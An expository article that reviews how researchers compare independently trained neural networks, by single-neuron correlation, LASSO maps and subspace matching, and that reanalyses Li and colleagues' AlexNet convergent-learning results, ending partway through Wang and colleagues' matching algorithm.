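# Do independently trained neural networks share neurons or only subspaces?

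## What it means for two training runs to match

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron outputs one number, computed by applying a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. It starts from random weights and usually takes the training examples in random order. A single number, the seed, determines both the starting weights and the order. Training with a different seed and everything else unchanged produces a network with different weights that performs about equally well.

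It is harder to tell whether two such networks are also alike on the inside. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared image classifiers to see whether they shared individual neurons or only groups of neurons that together carry the same information, and found some of each. The answer matters for interpretability, which tries to explain a network by its parts, because a part that appears in only one training run may not be worth much explaining. It could also help with averaging the weights of two separately trained networks, which works badly. Li and colleagues suggested that averaging might work better if one first knew which neurons in the two networks correspond.

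### A layer as a table

To compare two layers, researchers feed both networks the same inputs and record every neuron's output in a table for each network, with one row per input and one column per neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's representation as this table. Each column is a neuron's activation vector, the list of its outputs across all inputs. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image, one channel (one filter's outputs) counts as one neuron, and Li and colleagues treated each position in each image as a separate entry in the column.

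The comparison uses each neuron's activation vector, which describes what the neuron does on the chosen inputs. The weights can't be compared directly because they refer to neurons in the layer below, which also differ between the two networks.

The simplest way to compare two neurons is to correlate their activation vectors $x$ and $y$:

$$r = \frac{\text{mean}\big[(x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})\big]}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}$$

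where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ the standard deviations. A correlation of 1 means that the two neurons rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means no linear relation. Correlation ignores scale, and it should. Most of the networks at issue use the ReLU as their nonlinear function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. As *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out, one can multiply everything going into such a neuron by ten and divide everything going out by ten, and the network computes the same function as before. The size of a neuron's output is therefore a matter of bookkeeping, and so is its place in the order of the columns.

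Groups need one more idea. Take a set of neurons and form every possible weighted sum of their activation vectors. This collection is the span of the group, a subspace of the space of all possible columns. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, chose the span as their description of what a group represents, and the reason lies in what the next layer does. A neuron there computes

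$$\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{x} w_x z_x + b\Big)$$

where $z_x$ is the output of neuron $x$ in the present layer, $w_x$ the weight on it and $b$ a constant. Before the ReLU acts there is only a weighted sum, and the weights can be anything. So the next layer can pick out any direction in the span as easily as it can pick out a single neuron. If a group in one network and a group in another have the same span, then for every choice of weights on the first group there is a choice of weights on the second that gives the same sum on every input. In that sense the two groups hand on the same information, even if no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other.

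### From strict mappings to loose ones

A comparison still needs a rule for what counts as the same. The usual method is to choose a class of mappings, find the one that best turns one table into the other, and report how well it fits.

The strictest mappings in common use only reorder the neurons. One-to-one matching finds the reordering with the highest total correlation between paired neurons. Semi-matching is slightly less strict because it pairs each neuron with its most correlated counterpart, even if several neurons share the same one. Soft matching, which *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) defines alongside the looser methods, can divide each neuron's weight among several counterparts, so it can compare layers of different sizes. When the sizes are equal, it reduces to an ordinary reordering.

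A looser class lets each neuron be a weighted sum of a few neurons in the other network. Rotations are looser in a different way. They turn the whole space rigidly and keep all distances and angles between inputs. The term usually covers reflections too, which is why *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) can treat reorderings as a special case of rotations. The loosest of the four classes allows any linear map, which may stretch some directions, shrink others and mix every neuron with every other.

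These classes of maps can't all be ranked from strictest to loosest. Sums of a few neurons and rotations both include the reorderings, and both are linear maps, but neither class contains the other. A sum of a few neurons may stretch the space, which a rotation may not, while a rotation may blend a thousand neurons at once. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found a similar partial ordering in a related family of tests, which compare the distances between inputs. They call one test stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. For some of their tests, neither is stronger, so a pair of models can pass one and fail the other.

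The classes differ in how much freedom they give. For two layers of 1,000 neurons each, a reordering has no adjustable weights, a rotation has 499,500, and a linear map has a million.

### Why the looser fit always wins

Every reordering is a rotation, and every rotation is a linear map. So on the data used for fitting, the best linear map fits at least as well as the best rotation, which fits at least as well as the best reordering.

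In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of networks from separate training runs. They measured the average error left after the best mapping between them, as a fraction of the representation's diameter.

| Pair of networks | Reordering | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (a small language model) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
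| ResNet-18 (an image classifier) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

On the data used for fitting, the error in each row must fall from left to right whatever the networks learned, so the order of the three numbers is weak evidence. The size of the drops is more informative. Rotation removes nearly half of the error in the image classifier and about a third in the language model, and a full linear map removes comparatively little more. This suggests that the networks share structure that reordering misses, though part of each drop may come from the extra adjustable weights.

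A linear map fitted from 1,000 neurons to a column of pure noise, using 2,000 inputs, will account for about half of the variance in the noise. With 1,000 inputs or fewer, it will generally account for all of it. Klabunde and colleagues repeat an objection from earlier work that once layers have more neurons than there are inputs, a measure that is unchanged by any invertible linear map treats all layers of full rank as equivalent.

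Because a map between two networks can fit noise, it should be fitted on one set of inputs and scored on another. A map that has fitted only noise will predict nothing on the new inputs. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* to compare 44 vision and language models. They fitted one rotation for each pair of models on part of the data and scored it on the rest. They allowed only rotations because, they argued, high similarity under a more permissive mapping would be unsurprising. The problem is worse with nonlinear maps. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) warns that a deep network used as the mapping can produce a match even from an unrelated model, in which case the score measures the capacity of the mapping. Stopping at linear maps is at least principled,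 because the next layer applies a linear map anyway.

Even on held-out data, a score needs a chance level, meaning the score two layers would get if they shared nothing beyond their size and their inputs. One of the three measures used by Shang and colleagues tests whether the offset between two models points the same way for different inputs. It was between 0.87 and 0.96 in every condition, but it was just as high for untrained networks with random weights. Their main measure, the agreement on the direction from one input to another, was near zero for random networks and substantial for trained ones, so it reflects something about learning. Another way to get a chance level is to shuffle one network's inputs, so that each row of its table is paired with the wrong row of the other's, and recompute the score. Shi, Han and colleagues use this baseline in their framework.

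Strict matching scores should also be compared with a chance level. With 100 independent inputs and 1,000 unrelated neurons to choose from, a neuron's best correlation will be around 0.3 by chance. With 10,000 inputs, it will be around 0.03.

### Two neurons, rotated

Two networks can span exactly the same subspace without sharing a single neuron, even if each has only two neurons. Suppose that pictures vary in colour, which is warm (1) or cool (−1), and in shape, which is round (1) or angular (−1). All four combinations are equally common, so the two features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Network A has one neuron for colour and one for shape. Network B has one neuron for their sum and one for their difference, each divided by the square root of 2. This example leaves out the ReLU for now.

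| Picture | A1 (colour) | A2 (shape) | B1 (sum) | B2 (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm, round | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| warm, angular | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| cool, round | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| cool, angular | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

All four columns have mean 0 and variance 1, so the correlation between two columns is the average of their product. For A1 and B1 it is (1.41 + 0 + 0 + 1.41)/4, or 0.71. It is also 0.71 for A1 with B2 and for A2 with B1, but −0.71 for A2 with B2. The best one-to-one matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, both at 0.71, and semi-matching finds no higher correlations. Since 0.71 squared is one half, each neuron accounts for only half of its partner's variance.

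Yet (B1 + B2)/√2 is exactly A1, and (B1 − B2)/√2 is exactly A2. A linear map, in this case just a rotation, therefore predicts network A from network B without error, on new pictures as well as old ones. If each neuron of B blended 100 such features in equal parts, its best correlation with any neuron of A would be only 0.1, but the linear prediction would still be perfect.

With the ReLU back in place, the four pictures give (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) in network A, all different. In network B they give (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41), (0, 0) and (0, 0). The two cool pictures are now identical, and no later layer can separate them. The rotation has therefore changed what the two-neuron layer can do, although B could keep the distinction with four neurons, one for each sign of the sum and of the difference.

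Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes pass through a nonlinearity. These are the invertible matrices $M$ for which there is a matrix $N$ such that applying $M$ and then the nonlinearity always equals applying the nonlinearity and then $N$. For the ReLU, the only such matrices reorder the neurons and rescale them by positive amounts. With no nonlinearity, every invertible matrix qualifies. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, make the same point with word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents words. If the embedding is multiplied by any invertible matrix and the weights that follow by its inverse, the model's outputs stay the same although all the embedding's axes are different. They call a layer's axes privileged when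 something in the design, such as a ReLU, sets them apart from other directions.

This is consistent with the argument from the span, which starts from the outputs a layer has already produced. The next layer can form any linear combination of those outputs, but the ReLU limits which outputs the first layer can produce. Training may therefore treat neuron directions differently from other directions. Experiments can test how much it does, for example by rotating a trained layer and measuring the lost accuracy.

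### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated features, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. People observe this by looking at what activates a neuron. In *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Lawrence Chan mentions vision neurons that fire for both poetry and dice, and argues that people have found polysemantic neurons in every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models.

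One explanation of the observation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles, but a toy network of Elhage and colleagues fitted five features into two dimensions. The overlap causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up faint traces of others. Interference does little harm if features are rarely active together. The smallest example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores two features in a single number, positive for one and negative for the other, and reads them back with a ReLU on each sign. If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently, the reading fails only when both are present, which happens on 0.25% of inputs.

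When there are more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that neurons can also be polysemantic when there are no more features than dimensions, if the features lie along axes that are not the neurons. This happens in Network B. B1 is polysemantic because it responds to both warm colours and round shapes, but these two features are at right angles in a two-dimensional space, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them. In true superposition, no rotation can separate all the features, because there are more features than axes.

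Neurons like B1 can also exist for a good reason. Chan trained a small ReLU network to multiply two independent numbers, x and y. A natural way to do this is to approximate the squares of x + y and x − y and subtract one from the other, which gives 4xy. This method needs neurons for x + y and x − y. They will seem polysemantic to someone who tests the network by varying x and y separately, but not to someone who thinks of x + y and x − y as the features. Chan concedes that this is partly a matter of perspective, and doubts that it explains the starker cases in language models, where a neuron responds to inputs that look wholly unrelated.

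### Four meanings of "natural unit"

Comparing neurons with subspaces raises the question of what a network's parts are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) asks how best to carve a network "at its joints" and doubts that neurons or layers are the right divisions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers use "feature" to mean single neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary and nodes of a circuit, and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Some of the disagreement, though, seems to come from researchers using different criteria for what counts as a unit, of which there are at least four.

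A match may have to recur across seeds more often than chance would predict, and one well-matched pair of networks is weak evidence of this. Shi, Han and colleagues set a tolerance and a probability in advance, and call agreement reliable only if newly trained pairs meet the tolerance with that probability. Recurrence doesn't make a representation correct, because two runs can agree on a quirk of the training set. Nelson and colleagues separate a representation's consistency across runs from its agreement with the real factors behind the data.

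One might require a unit to survive changes that preserve the network's function. Neurons in a ReLU layer meet this requirement because the permitted changes only reorder and rescale them, but the axes of a word embedding do not. Measures used to compare networks should also be unaffected by such changes. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) reports a statistic that varied between exact rewritings of one model, which affected decisions that depended on it. Fitting a rotation to a ReLU layer has a similar weakness. Multiplying one neuron's output by ten and undoing this in the next layer preserves the function but changes the distances between the layer's representations of different inputs, so the best rotation may fit worse. The correlations between neurons and the span of their activations stay the same.

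Another possible criterion is that later layers use the candidate as a unit. These layers can read any direction in the span, and correlations between two tables of activations don't show which ones they do read. Testing this requires altering the candidate inside the network and checking whether the output changes as expected. A unit that meets this criterion may be neither a neuron nor a plain direction. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) found that some units with a causal influence on behaviour are products of two vectors, one for an item and one for the role it fills.

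Finally, a person may have to be able to describe it briefly. Neurons with short descriptions are easier to assemble into an account of what the network computes, which is why interpretability researchers care about polysemantic ones. Single neurons have often been hard to describe this way. Chan cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. A short explanation captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. A good description also does not guarantee the other properties. Shi, Li and colleagues note that a network need not use a feature that is easy to describe, and a subspace of several hundred dimensions could recur in every run without anyone being able to say briefly what it is for.

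## Four AlexNets compared neuron by neuron and group by group

The question of whether networks share neurons or only subspaces goes back to the experiment by Li and colleagues. According to *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), a paper on comparing independently trained networks, they were apparently the first to ask directly whether such networks learn the same representations.

Li and colleagues trained four networks based on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, called conv1 to conv5, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. They trained the networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. AlexNet's designers had split the original network across two graphics processors, so neurons in some layers received input from only half of the layer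 below. Li and colleagues removed the split because it imposes groups on the neurons, and they wanted to study only the groups that form during training.

The four networks, Net1 to Net4, started from different random weights. Their top-1 accuracies (the share of validation images for which the top-ranked label is correct) were 58.65%, 58.73%, 58.79% and 58.84%. The original AlexNet reached 59.3%.

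Li and colleagues then ran the whole ImageNet validation set through the networks and computed correlations between neurons in the same layer, both within a network and between networks. The clustering described below uses both kinds of correlation. Each conv1 neuron is a channel with outputs at 55 × 55 positions, so each image adds 3,025 entries to its activation vector. Nearly all the comparisons they report are between Net1 and Net2.

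### Matching single neurons

In conv1 the best pairs correlate at close to 1 and the worst at about 0.3. Li and colleagues also looked at the image patches that activate each neuron most. The patches are nearly the same in both networks for the best pairs but not for the worst, where the feature seems not to be represented in the other network, "at least not by a single neuron". The share of Net1 neurons with no counterpart in Net2 above a correlation of 0.5 varies widely between layers.

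| Layer | Neurons | No counterpart above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

A threshold of 0.5 is lenient, since a neuron that just reaches it accounts for only a quarter of its partner's variance. Even so, only about 30 of the 384 neurons in conv4 reach it. Matching gets worse with depth up to conv4 and then improves somewhat. Li and colleagues write that average correlations are highest in conv1 and conv5, which is hard to reconcile with these shares, because conv5 has more unmatched neurons than conv2 or conv3. The table better supports their later grouping of conv5 with conv3 and conv4 as the less convergent layers.

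Correlation only detects linear relations, so the unmatched neurons might have had partners related to them nonlinearly. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one neuron's output reduces uncertainty about the other's, whatever the form of the relation. They estimated it from 60,000 random samples, sorting each neuron's outputs into bins that each held 5% of the values, plus one bin for the many outputs at or near zero. The results looked much the same, and seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 did not change.

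Even unrelated neurons are likely to show some correlation, because the positions within one photograph are not independent and almost any edge detector responds more to a cluttered street than to a blank sky. Li and colleagues report no comparison with untrained networks that would show how large this correlation is. It hardly matters for pairs with correlations near 1, but it could account for most of a correlation of 0.3.

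Li and colleagues concluded that the poorly matched neurons are rare and "not always learned". But comparing one pair of networks can't show that a feature is rare, because a Net1 neuron with no counterpart in Net2 might have one in Net3 and Net4. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, a later audit of dozens of vision models, makes the broader criticism that studies in the field typically examine a handful of models on one dataset.

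They also asked whether polysemantic neurons, such as those that fire for both wheels and faces, recur in every network because they are useful, or are imperfect features that one training run happened to settle on. They suggested that matching could help tell these apart, but did not try it.

Two neurons can correlate well and still differ greatly in how strongly they respond. In conv2, a Net1 neuron that responds to horizontal lines has an average output of 121.8, while similar neurons in Net2 and Net4 average about 27. Sorting a layer's neurons by average output gives almost the same curve in all four networks, but different features rank highest. The most active edge detector in conv1 is horizontal in Net1 and Net4 and vertical in Net2 and Net3. This surprised Li and colleagues, who had expected the data to make the same features highly active in every network.

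In *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020) used the same correlation-based matching to reorder one network's neurons before looking for a path through weight space to another network along which accuracy drops little. Networks along the path were more accurate with the reordering than without it. So even an imperfect one-to-one matching captures something about how the weights function, which correlations between activations can't establish by themselves.

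### Six neurons against five

For most conv1 neurons, particularly the well-matched ones, one-to-one matching and semi-matching choose the same partner. Where they differ, the one-to-one partner is often much worse. Li and colleagues hypothesized that this happens when two networks span the same subspace with different numbers of neurons. For example, Net1 might use six neurons to span a subspace for human faces, while Net2 uses five. One-to-one matching can give five of the Net1 neurons a reasonable partner, but it must pair the sixth with a leftover Net2 neuron that may have nothing to do with faces. Semi-matching lets the sixth share a partner with one of the others, so its correlation stays high.

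If this is right, a very low one-to-one correlation can arise because the two networks have different numbers of neurons for the same feature, so it is weak evidence that the second network lacks the feature. The hypothesis doesn't explain why the correlation also falls to 0.3 for some neurons under semi-matching, which lets several neurons share a counterpart. Either Net2 lacks the features these neurons detect, or it represents each feature across several neurons, none of which resembles the original very closely. To find out which, one has to predict the original neuron from several Net2 neurons at once.

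### Predicting a neuron from a few others

A one-to-one matching is itself a crude prediction: it estimates each neuron in one network by copying a single neuron from the other. Li and colleagues relaxed this by fitting a linear map with a penalty on its weights, a method known as the LASSO. Write $x_j$ for the outputs of one network's neurons in a layer, $y_i$ for the outputs of the other's, and $W_{ij}$ for the weight with which neuron $j$ helps to predict neuron $i$. The fit minimises

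$$\sum_i \text{mean}\Big[\Big(y_i - \sum_j W_{ij}x_j\Big)^2\Big] + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |W_{ij}|$$

The left-hand term is the prediction error. The other term, called an L1 penalty, is $\lambda$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Shrinking a weight by a given amount lowers the penalty equally however small the weight already is, so a weight that doesn't reduce the error enough to offset its penalty ends up at zero. (A penalty on squared weights would be almost zero for small weights and leave most of them slightly above or below zero.) Raising $\lambda$ therefore makes each prediction rely on fewer neurons. With $\lambda$ at zero, every neuron may contribute.

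In a convolutional layer, the map uses the same weights at every position and combines only outputs from that position, so it can't shift or blur the image. Li and colleagues took the activations after the ReLU and normalized them so that every neuron had mean zero and the same variance. Otherwise, the few neurons with very large outputs would have dominated the error, and the map could have had a low error while predicting the rest poorly.

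They tried six penalties, from zero to 10⁻¹. In conv1 and conv2, a penalty as high as 10⁻³ set most of the weights to zero but barely raised the error. For conv1 they chose a slightly stronger penalty, 10⁻²·⁶, at which the map used an average of 4.7 of the 96 neurons for each prediction. For conv2 they kept 10⁻³, and the map used an average of 2.5 of 256. They also found two conv1 neurons in Net2 that could each be predicted from only three Net1 neurons.

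In conv1, the map with 4.7 neurons per prediction had an error of 0.235, 38% higher than the 0.170 for the map without a penalty. Li and colleagues called this a good trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. Their statement that a sparse map is nearly as accurate as a dense one applies to the penalty of 10⁻³, where the conv1 error was 0.172.

### From weights to groups

A sparse map shows which neurons help to predict which, but 96 separate predictions don't yet make a set of groups. To find groups in conv1, Li and colleagues put the weights into one large table covering the neurons of both networks:

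$$B = \begin{pmatrix} I & W \\ W^{\top} & I \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $W^{\top}$ is $W$ with its rows and columns exchanged. They then applied bottom-up hierarchical clustering, which finds the largest off-diagonal weight, joins the two neurons it connects, and treats them as one item from then on. It repeats this until all the neurons are in one cluster, comparing groups by the average weight between their members. Joining the 192 neurons of the two conv1 layers takes 191 steps, and the sequence of joins forms a tree.

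Most of the smallest joins paired one neuron from Net1 with one from Net2, consistent with the matching results. A little higher in the tree, several neurons from one network joined several from the other. Li and colleagues enlarged two of these groups, both containing four neurons per network, and described them as four-dimensional subspaces that both networks span. They were looking for subspaces that networks share but span with different neurons, and these are their most direct examples.

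The clustering shows that the map puts large weights between the members of a group, but not how well four neurons in one network predict the four in the other. Li and colleagues give no error for the separate groups, and two groups can be strongly linked even if their spans only partly overlap. The table is also approximate because it uses $W^{\top}$ as the map in the opposite direction. That is correct only if $W$ is a rotation, and a map fitted with an L1 penalty generally isn't one. Li and colleagues note that a separately fitted map could replace $W^{\top}$. They also point out that the procedure is greedy, so it never undoes a join, even if a different early choice would have led to better groups later.

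In a supplement they tried a less greedy method, spectral clustering, which starts from the correlations and doesn't use the fitted weights. They drew a graph with a point for every neuron of both networks and a line between two neurons wherever their correlation exceeded a threshold, with the correlation as the line's weight. The graph's Laplacian is $L = D - C$, where $C$ is the matrix of line weights and $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the total weight of the lines at each neuron. If the graph fell into $k$ groups with no lines between them, $L$ would have exactly $k$ independent eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, and one could choose them so that each is constant on one group and zero elsewhere. This remains roughly true when weak lines connect the groups. The method therefore uses the entries of the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates for the neurons. Members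 of a group land close together, so a standard clustering method can separate the groups.

Li and colleagues began with 40 clusters in conv1 and 100 in each of the other layers, then split the large clusters further. In some conv1 clusters, neurons from both networks detect edges at the same angle. One conv2 cluster holds three neurons from each network that respond to red and magenta objects. Another cluster is closer to the six-against-five hypothesis. It has four neurons from Net1 and three from Net2 that respond to green objects, which confirms that two networks can devote different numbers of neurons to similar features. This does not establish whether the four and the three span the same subspace, because the method only requires them to correlate.

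Some clusters contain neurons from only one network. The procedure produced 130, 155 and 131 clusters in conv3, conv4 and conv5. Li and colleagues plotted only the first 100 for each of these layers to leave out a tail of clusters with no similarity between the networks.

Both methods look for small groups and would have missed large ones. The correlations in an even blend of 100 neurons would fall below the threshold, which is 0.2 in the published conv2 example, and the L1 penalty would discourage using 100 weights for one prediction. Only the map without a penalty could have found sharing on that scale, if it was well trained.

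### Local and distributed codes

Li and colleagues presented the work at a 2016 conference as a question about "local or distributed" codes. They opened with the "grandmother neuron", an old idea from neuroscience of a single cell that responds only to one's grandmother. In a local code each neuron stands for something by itself, whereas in a distributed code the meaning lies in a pattern across many neurons, and a single neuron may mean little.

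Li and colleagues tested this by comparing networks. If every neuron had a good one-to-one match, they would have suspected a local code across the whole layer. They reasoned that a network could have used any of a vast number of other directions, so a direction that several networks find must be important, independent of the others, or privileged in some other way. If predicting one network from the other had required a dense linear map, they would have called the code fully distributed. Each neuron would then be one of many possible axes for a large subspace, and nothing would lead training to the same axes twice.

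Li and colleagues reported results between these for conv1 and conv2. Some neurons match one-to-one, which suggests a local code for those features. Others have no good single match, but a few neurons together predict them, which the paper called a slightly distributed code. On this reading, a layer uses more than one kind of code, and the right unit of comparison may differ from one neuron to the next.

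A neuron's recurrence across networks is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of a local code, since two runs can also share a quirk of their training. A few neurons in another network might also predict a neuron poorly, because the rest of its activity is spread over a hundred others or absent from that network. The label "slightly distributed" is justified only where the sparse prediction is good.

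### How much the maps predict

Li and colleagues list among their main findings that several networks share the low-dimensional subspaces their neurons span, but not the particular neurons. They don't say which layers this applies to. Later work still cites them for this finding, including *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which says more cautiously that networks can share subspaces in this way. The prediction errors that Li and colleagues published can be used to check how far the finding holds.

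The errors need to be compared with a baseline, the error of a map that always predicts zero. Li and colleagues don't report this baseline, but the strongest penalty, 10⁻¹, should push nearly all the weights to zero, so its errors, which range from 0.477 to 0.517, can serve as an estimate. After the rescaling, a layer's activations for one image have a squared length of about 1, so predicting zero gives a squared error of about 1. The networks were built in Caffe, a software package whose *Euclidean Loss Layer* halves the squared error. If Li and colleagues used that function, predicting zero would give an error of about 0.5, which likely explains the values they found.

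The percentages below are calculations from the published errors and show how much of the error at the strongest penalty each map removes.

| Layer | Error at strongest penalty | Lowest error | Removed by best map | Removed without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.517 | 0.162 | 69% | 67% |
| conv2 | 0.514 | 0.337 | 34% | 28% |
| conv3 | 0.496 | 0.383 | 23% | 13% |
| conv4 | 0.488 | 0.423 | 13% | 2% |
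| conv5 | 0.477 | 0.436 | 9% | −1% |

With 0.5 as the level for every layer, the best maps remove 68%, 33%, 23%, 15% and 13%, so the results barely depend on the choice of level.

In conv1 the claim holds up fairly well. A linear map accounts for more than two thirds of the variance in the other network's neurons, and the sparse map, with 4.7 neurons per prediction, still accounts for about 55%. In conv2 even the best map accounts for only a third. The sparse map there uses 2.5 neurons per prediction and accounts for about 24%, so the small groups it found miss about three quarters of the variance. Needing fewer neurons per prediction does not necessarily mean that conv2 has a more local code than conv1, because an L1 penalty also removes weights when they would add little to the prediction.

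The results for conv3 to conv5 are too poor to support any claim about shared subspaces. Li and colleagues drew no strong conclusions from these layers, omitted further results for them, and wrote that they did not yet fully understand the failure. The representations may really be different, or the fitting may have gone wrong.

The fitting seems to have gone wrong, at least in part, judging by the last column of the table. The map without a penalty is the least constrained of the six, so it should have the lowest error on the data used for fitting. But the lowest error came with a penalty of 10⁻⁴ in conv1 to conv4 and 10⁻³ in conv5. Either the errors were measured on images not used for fitting and the unpenalised maps had overfitted, or 4,500 training steps were too few to reach the best weights.

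Undertraining looks more likely than overfitting. Each conv5 neuron requires only 256 weights, and one image supplies 169 positions to fit them on, so the map would overfit badly only if it were fitted on very few images. The matching results also suggest undertraining. A quarter of the conv5 neurons have a counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. A map that used only that counterpart for each of these neurons, and predicted nothing for the rest, would remove more than 6% of the layer's error. The unpenalised map could have used the same weights, but it removed none of the error, or 3% if 0.5 is the error from predicting nothing. The low percentages in the deeper layers are therefore best read as lower limits on what a linear map could predict.

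Other experiments also suggest that networks share more there than these maps show. Li and colleagues took the idea of a mapping layer from *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014), which used one to join the lower layers of a similar ImageNet classifier to the upper layers of AlexNet. AlexNet alone misclassified 43% of images. The joined network misclassified 46% when joined at conv2, conv3 or conv4, and 50% when joined at conv5. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) mentions a similar result from 2021 for networks with the same design but different starting weights.

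These maps had an easier task in one respect, because Lenc and Vedaldi trained them to get the classification right, while Li and colleagues' maps had to reproduce every neuron's activity, including activity that has no bearing on the label. When Lenc and Vedaldi fitted maps within a single network to undo the effect of turning an image upside down, the maps trained to reproduce activations came closer to the right activations from conv3 onwards, but gave much worse classifications than the maps trained to classify. Two conv4 layers could therefore be similar in most of what matters for the label and still differ in much of their neurons' activity. Lenc and Vedaldi also found maps harder to learn after the ReLU, where Li and colleagues fitted theirs, than before it.

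The evidence supports shared subspaces well in conv1 and partly in conv2. They remain untested in the deeper layers, where single neurons match worst and shared groups would have explained the most. Wang and colleagues, including Hopcroft from the original team, later called the methods for finding groups "somewhat heuristic" and replaced them with an exact definition of when two groups match. Almost all convolutional layers had very little in common under that definition.

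## A strict test of whether groups of neurons span the same space

Wang and colleagues defined a match between two groups of neurons by comparing their spans directly. Take a set $X$ of neurons from a layer of one network and a set $Y$ from the same layer of another, and write $\mathbf{z}_v$ for the activation vector of neuron $v$. The two sets form an approximate match if

$$\text{dist}(\mathbf{z}_x, \text{span}\,\mathbf{z}_Y) \le \varepsilon\,\|\mathbf{z}_x\| \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X$$

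and the same holds for every neuron in $Y$ with the span of $X$. The distance is the error of the best linear prediction of a neuron from the other group, and dividing it by the length of the neuron's own activation vector gives a relative error. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the two spans must be identical.

A tolerance of 0.3 is stricter than it sounds, because it allows only $\varepsilon^2$, or 9%, of a neuron's squared length to go unexplained. If the activation vectors have mean zero, this is also a share of variance, and we can calculate how strongly two single neurons must correlate to match.

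| Tolerance | Share the other group must explain | Correlation needed for a one-to-one match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 98% | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.87 |

The correlation of 0.5 that served as a threshold for the AlexNets would correspond to a tolerance of 0.87.

### Maximum and simple matches

Adding neurons to a group never shrinks its span, so a neuron that was close enough to the span stays close enough. The union of two matches is therefore also a match, and any two layers have a single maximum match, the union of all their matches. Wang and colleagues' overall score, the maximum matching similarity, is the fraction of all neurons in the two layers that belong to the maximum match.

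The score doesn't show whether the sharing happens between individual neurons or only between larger groups. To distinguish these cases, Wang and colleagues define a simple match as a match that isn't the union of smaller ones. In the earlier example, the two neurons for colour and shape form a simple match with the two neurons for their sum and difference. The two pairs match exactly, but no smaller selection of these four neurons matches at any tolerance below 0.71.

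Every match is a union of simple matches, a result Wang and colleagues call the decomposition theorem. It holds because any match that isn't simple is a union of smaller matches, which can be split in the same way until only simple ones remain. The splitting must end because the number of neurons is finite. The sizes of the simple matches therefore indicate the scale at which two layers agree. Many one-to-one simple matches would mean that the networks share neurons. Wang and colleagues argue that if all the simple matches are large, the networks differ at least in their details.

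Unlike a prime factor, a simple match can contain a smaller one. Suppose that one network has neurons with activation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other has (1, 0) and (1, 1). The two copies of (1, 0) form a simple match. All four neurons form another, and removing the smaller match leaves two neurons that don't match. A match can also have more than one decomposition into simple matches.

Under this definition, six neurons in one network can match five in another only if at least one of the six is a weighted sum of the others, or close enough to one for the tolerance to cover the difference. If no neuron in either group is a weighted sum of the others in its group, an exact match requires equal numbers of neurons.

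### Deleting neurons until a match remains

Wang and colleagues find the maximum match by elimination. Their algorithm starts with both complete layers and deletes every neuron of network 1 that lies too far from the span of network 2's neurons. It then deletes every neuron of network 2 that lies too far from the span of network 1's remaining neurons, and keeps alternating until there are no more neurons to delete. It never deletes a neuron that belongs to a match, because the neurons it matches in the other network are still present and their span is close enough to it. The remaining neurons therefore include every match, and they satisfy the definition of a match themselves, so they are the maximum match.

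This invented example has three neurons on each side. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be uncorrelated signals with mean zero and length 1.

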